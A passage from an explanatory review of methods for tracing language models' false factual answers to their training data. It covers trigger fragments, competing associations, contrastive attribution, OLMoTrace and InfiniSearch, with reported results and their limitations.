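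In one example, the model OLMo-7B completes a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". It names singers born elsewhere. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. John composed songs for the film, but the added sentence is no reason to choose him.

To find a trigger, Sun and colleagues create 512 variants of the question by swapping random tokens for similar ones. They build up fragments one token at a time, keeping the 20 with the strongest association at each length. They test the chosen fragment by surrounding it with new text, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT, and counting how often the false output returns. With fragments half as long as the question, it returned 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B and 46.5% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 27.5% and 19.8% for the best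 other method. On biographies, the part of the test closest to factual recall, the new method's rates were only 17.3% and 29.0%, though no other method exceeded 4.9%. The comparison favours the new method because its search maximises almost the same quantity that the test measures.

Sun and colleagues looked for the link to training data in Dolma, the public corpus used to train OLMo-7B. Among the documents that contain a fragment, they measured the share in which the false output follows it. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment triggered that output in the model. They also show, for a simplified network, that the rarer a fragment is in the training data, the less training can correct its associations. Training may therefore leave a rare but correct association weak while strengthening a common, misleading one.

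The corpus match is loose, because a document counts if it contains the tokens in the right order, even when they are scattered over thousands of tokens and nothing connects them. Sun and colleagues did not remove any documents and retrain the model, so the 0.72 is a correlation over many fragments and does not test any one explanation. The search also works just as well on true answers, where it might find that "Reisz" and "engraver" trigger "Linz". Finding a trigger is therefore not evidence that an answer is false.

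### Whether frequency makes the wrong association win

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, study questions with two candidate answers, where a model knows the relevant facts but still picks the wrong candidate. They describe this as a competition between an association that leads to the right answer, $k_r$, and one that leads to the wrong answer, $k_w$:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}.$$

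Here $\pi$ is how common an association is in the training data, and $P(x \mid k)$ is how well the question's wording fits it. Suppose the corpus links the name Reisz to Graz ten times as often as to Linz, because of the printer, but the word "engraver" fits the Linz association four times as well. If the omitted constant is 1, the odds of Linz against Graz are 4 to 10, and the model gives "Linz" a probability of 29%. The formula assumes that a model weighs associations in proportion to their frequency in its training data.

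To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three models on 40 sentences about each person. In the balanced condition, two sentences linked each person to each of two institutions. In the most unbalanced condition, 28 sentences linked one person in the pair to the first institution and two linked that person to the second, with the numbers reversed for the other person. The test questions included biographies that connected both people to the institution mentioned, so the biographies gave no reason to prefer either person.

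The table shows how much the preference for the wrong person grew when the question mentioned the institution linked to that person in training, instead of the one linked to the right person. Values are in log-probability per token, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Balanced | Half the maximum imbalance | Maximum imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
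| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

The preference for the wrong name grew with the imbalance in all three models. In Ministral, the maximum imbalance raised the wrong name's typical token probability relative to the right name's by a factor of about 1.8, compared with only about 1.07 in Llama. Because the researchers controlled the training sentences, this is causal evidence that frequency strengthens an association. But the scores measure preference, so they don't show how many answers became wrong.

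However, a strong association does not predict an error. On real questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues blanked out keywords such as the name of an award and measured the change in the model's preference between the candidates. The average change was 0.45 for questions the model got wrong and 0.50 for those it got right, compared with 0.04 or less for unrelated words of the same length. When they asked the model to describe each scientist, it mentioned a keyword more often for the scientist whose profile the keyword came from, by 34 percentage points on questions it had got wrong and 32 on the others. Two keywords favoured opposite candidates slightly more often in wrong answers (19.3% of keyword pairs) than in right ones (13.7%).

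Another test used 91 wrong answers in which two keywords had opposite effects. The model answered each question ten times with different parts blanked out.

| Part blanked out | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| Keyword favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Unrelated words of the same length | 38.0% | 60.1% |
| Keyword favouring the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
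| Both keywords | 25.9% | 70.5% |

The misleading keyword clearly contributed to these errors, but without it the model still gave the wrong answer 45% of the time. The first row also shows that many of the errors were unstable, since the model often answered correctly on another attempt. The researchers did not count how often these scientists and keywords occur together in the model's training text, so the link between these real errors and frequency is an extrapolation from the results for fictional people.

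Tong and colleagues also built a detector that removes the most influential keyword and measures how the model's preference changes. On questions about scientists where the model had shown it knew the facts, the detector's AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. It reached 0.949 on TriviaQA, which doesn't fit their explanation well. They expect the detector to work best on errors caused by distracting associations, but they attribute only 11% of the TriviaQA errors to distraction and 48% to wrong knowledge. These labels come from further questions to the model, so "wrong knowledge" need not mean that the corpus contained a falsehood. Some of the detector's success could also come from its use of the model's hidden states, or from the TriviaQA test, which makes the model choose between the reference answer and a prepared wrong one.

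### Subtracting the influence on the right answer

Blanking out a keyword identifies the misleading part of a question, but not the documents that made it misleading. Influence scores could identify those, though they often miss the source of a fact. They also give credit to documents that would support almost any answer to the question. Contrastive attribution removes this shared part by subtracting a document's influence on the right answer from its influence on the wrong one:

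$$S^c(z) = S(\text{wrong answer}, z) - S(\text{right answer}, z).$$

A list of Austrian towns might have an influence of 0.10 on both "Graz" and "Linz", so its contrastive score would be zero. The printer's biography might have an influence of 0.08 on "Graz" and 0.01 on "Linz", so its score would be 0.07. The list would rank first by ordinary influence, but the biography would rank first by contrastive score.

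Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, introduced this method for models that summarise news. They avoided the Hessian by training one copy of the model for a few steps on corrected summaries and another on the faulty ones. A training example scores highly if its loss is greater in the copy trained on corrected summaries than in the other copy. They then trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to rank the whole training set.

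Their first test planted errors in the training data, such as summaries that named China where the article was about England. Given five faulty summaries for each kind of swap, the method separated planted examples from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for BM25. For the swap of London for Belfast, removing the subtraction lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when few false alarms rank near the top, from 0.96 to 0.18.

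Ladhak and colleagues also tested the methods on real errors by counterfactual retraining. They corrected 20 summaries that named people absent from the article, removed the training examples that each method identified as the source of the errors, and fine-tuned the model again.

| Examples removed | Number | Summaries naming someone absent from the article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% |
| TracIn's choice | 50,000 | 17.86% |
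| BM25's choice | 50,000 | 14.81% |
| Contrastive method's choice | 20,000 | 11.90% |
| Contrastive method's choice | 50,000 | 5.24% |
| All examples with such a name | 23,000 | 7.14% |

Removing the 50,000 examples TracIn selected barely changed the error rate, so the improvement did not come just from training on less data. Word overlap with the reference summaries fell slightly, from 44.5 to 42.5 on a scale of 100. But the model's errors were departures from a supplied article, not failures of factual recall, and they reflect a habit it learned from thousands of examples. The experiment explains why the model added names so often, but not why a particular summary named a particular person.

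Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, planted the same kinds of swaps and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter chat models. Their version of the earlier contrastive method had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69, depending on the model, below BM25's 0.74. The method may transfer poorly to models that know a lot before fine-tuning, or the re-implementation may have been weaker than the original.

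Wu and colleagues improved on this by averaging influence over several checkpoints and subtracting the influence computed on the model before fine-tuning. The average AUROC rose to 0.92 for Llama 2, 0.90 for Qwen2 and 0.87 for Mistral. In the test that swapped England for China, omitting the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.68. The subtraction needs a copy of the model from before it saw the relevant data, which is simple for fine-tuning but would require an early checkpoint for a fact learned in pre-training. Wu and colleagues had planted the swaps, so they knew which examples contained them, but they did not remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain.

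### Matching an answer to training text

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, makes no attempt to estimate influence. It searches for passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest matching passage starting at each position in the answer, and drop any that lie inside a longer match.
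2. Keep the passages made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the question and answer.

The first step uses a suffix array like infini-gram's. Suppose the corpus contains "born in Linz died in Graz" and the model writes "born in Linz in 1820". In the array's sorted list of corpus suffixes, the model's phrase would fall directly after the corpus text, and their shared opening, "born in Linz", is the longest match. One search per position in the answer is therefore enough, and tracing a typical answer through 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

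The index also covers the data from OLMo's later training stages, though presumably not the text that a model writes itself during reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues describe an answer stating that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the sentence and lists ten documents containing it, and a user can open the original web page to judge whether it is reliable. For "Reisz was born in Graz", the tool might highlight only "was born in Graz" and show biographies of other people. That would fit the template explanation, but many correct answers would match in the same way.

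GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, meaning they were on the right topic but did not necessarily support the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

### From a question to the training text

*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) describes a search tool that also finds text with different wording. A language model extracts the main terms from a claim and suggests synonyms and related terms. The tool combines these into searches for documents containing two terms, such as "vicarious trauma" and "cognitive schemas", and two small models then rank the results by meaning.

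One comparison of the two tools used an answer from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to a question about what vicarious trauma is and how to cope with it. Part of the answer was that the symptoms can resemble those of first-hand trauma and include anxiety, depression, burnout and a changed outlook on life. OLMoTrace matched the list of symptoms to passages about other subjects, including the effects of nicotine and caffeine and the risks of perfectionism.

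For InfiniSearch, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to split the paragraph into eleven claims and searched for each one. For the claim about outlook on life, the top result described how vicarious trauma changes a helper's view of themselves, other people and the world. This is a plausible source, though it shares few words with the answer. The top result for burnout was less convincing because the excerpt said that positive experiences can reduce burnout among advocates but did not call burnout a symptom of vicarious trauma.

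When the researchers added OLMoTrace's documents to the InfiniSearch results, the best of them ranked 84.5th on average. InfiniSearch's own ranking model produced this order, so the comparison is not independent. The answer was also broadly correct, so the example shows how to find supporting text, not the origin of an error. The choice of search terms could be a problem when tracing an error. A model asked to expand a claim about an engraver might never suggest searching for a printer, and the search would then miss the documents responsible.

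A failed search is also weak evidence for the first cause, that no relevant text exists. On a standard retrieval test with a much smaller corpus, the tool's first 1,000 results included 39% of the relevant documents, compared with 35% for BM25 and 81% for the best system reported. The corpus could therefore contain text about Reisz's birthplace even if Ruckdeschel and colleagues' tool found none.

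### Retraining and the need for the right answer

| Method | Change to the training data | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence associations | None | The output to trace |
| Competing associations | Added sentences about fictional people | Two candidate answers |
| Contrastive attribution (Ladhak and colleagues) | Removed the blamed examples and retrained | Corrected outputs |
| Contrastive attribution (Wu and colleagues) | Planted errors, but removed nothing | Correct and false outputs |
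| OLMoTrace | None | The answer to trace |
| InfiniSearch | None | The claims to trace |

Only Ladhak and colleagues, who studied summaries, removed the training examples their method identified as causes and checked whether the errors went away. None of these experiments traced a false answer about the world to particular pre-training documents and then eliminated it by removing them. The explanations for factual recall therefore remain plausible but unconfirmed, though experiments on planted errors and invented people support them.

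The methods with the strongest causal evidence also need the most information in advance. Subtracting the influence on "Linz" requires knowing that "Linz" is correct. Using the model's second choice instead would avoid this requirement, but if that choice were Salzburg, the contrast would find documents that favour Graz over Salzburg rather than over Linz. If the model had correctly answered "Linz", the same calculation would find documents that favour Linz over its second choice, and the scores would not distinguish the two cases. The keyword detector has a similar limitation when its pair of candidates always includes the right answer. Tong and colleagues let a language model propose the alternative on two other question sets, but neither tests factual recall, because one consists of maths problems and the other supplies a passage to read.

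Contrastive methods are therefore better suited to fixing a reported error than to warning about an unreported one. A developer who learns that Reisz was born in Linz can look for training documents that make the model more likely to answer "Graz", then correct them or add better ones.

Some research called hallucination attribution does not examine training data. *HART* (Liang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that labels a false passage with a likely type of mistake, such as confusing two entities, and retrieves evidence against the passage from a collection drawn from Wikipedia and official websites. Language models assigned most of the labels based on the text itself, and people checked samples, so labeling "Graz" an "entity mismatch" would not show that the printer's biography caused the error. The retrieved evidence could still supply the right answer that a contrastive method needs,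 but finding that evidence would already have revealed the mistake.
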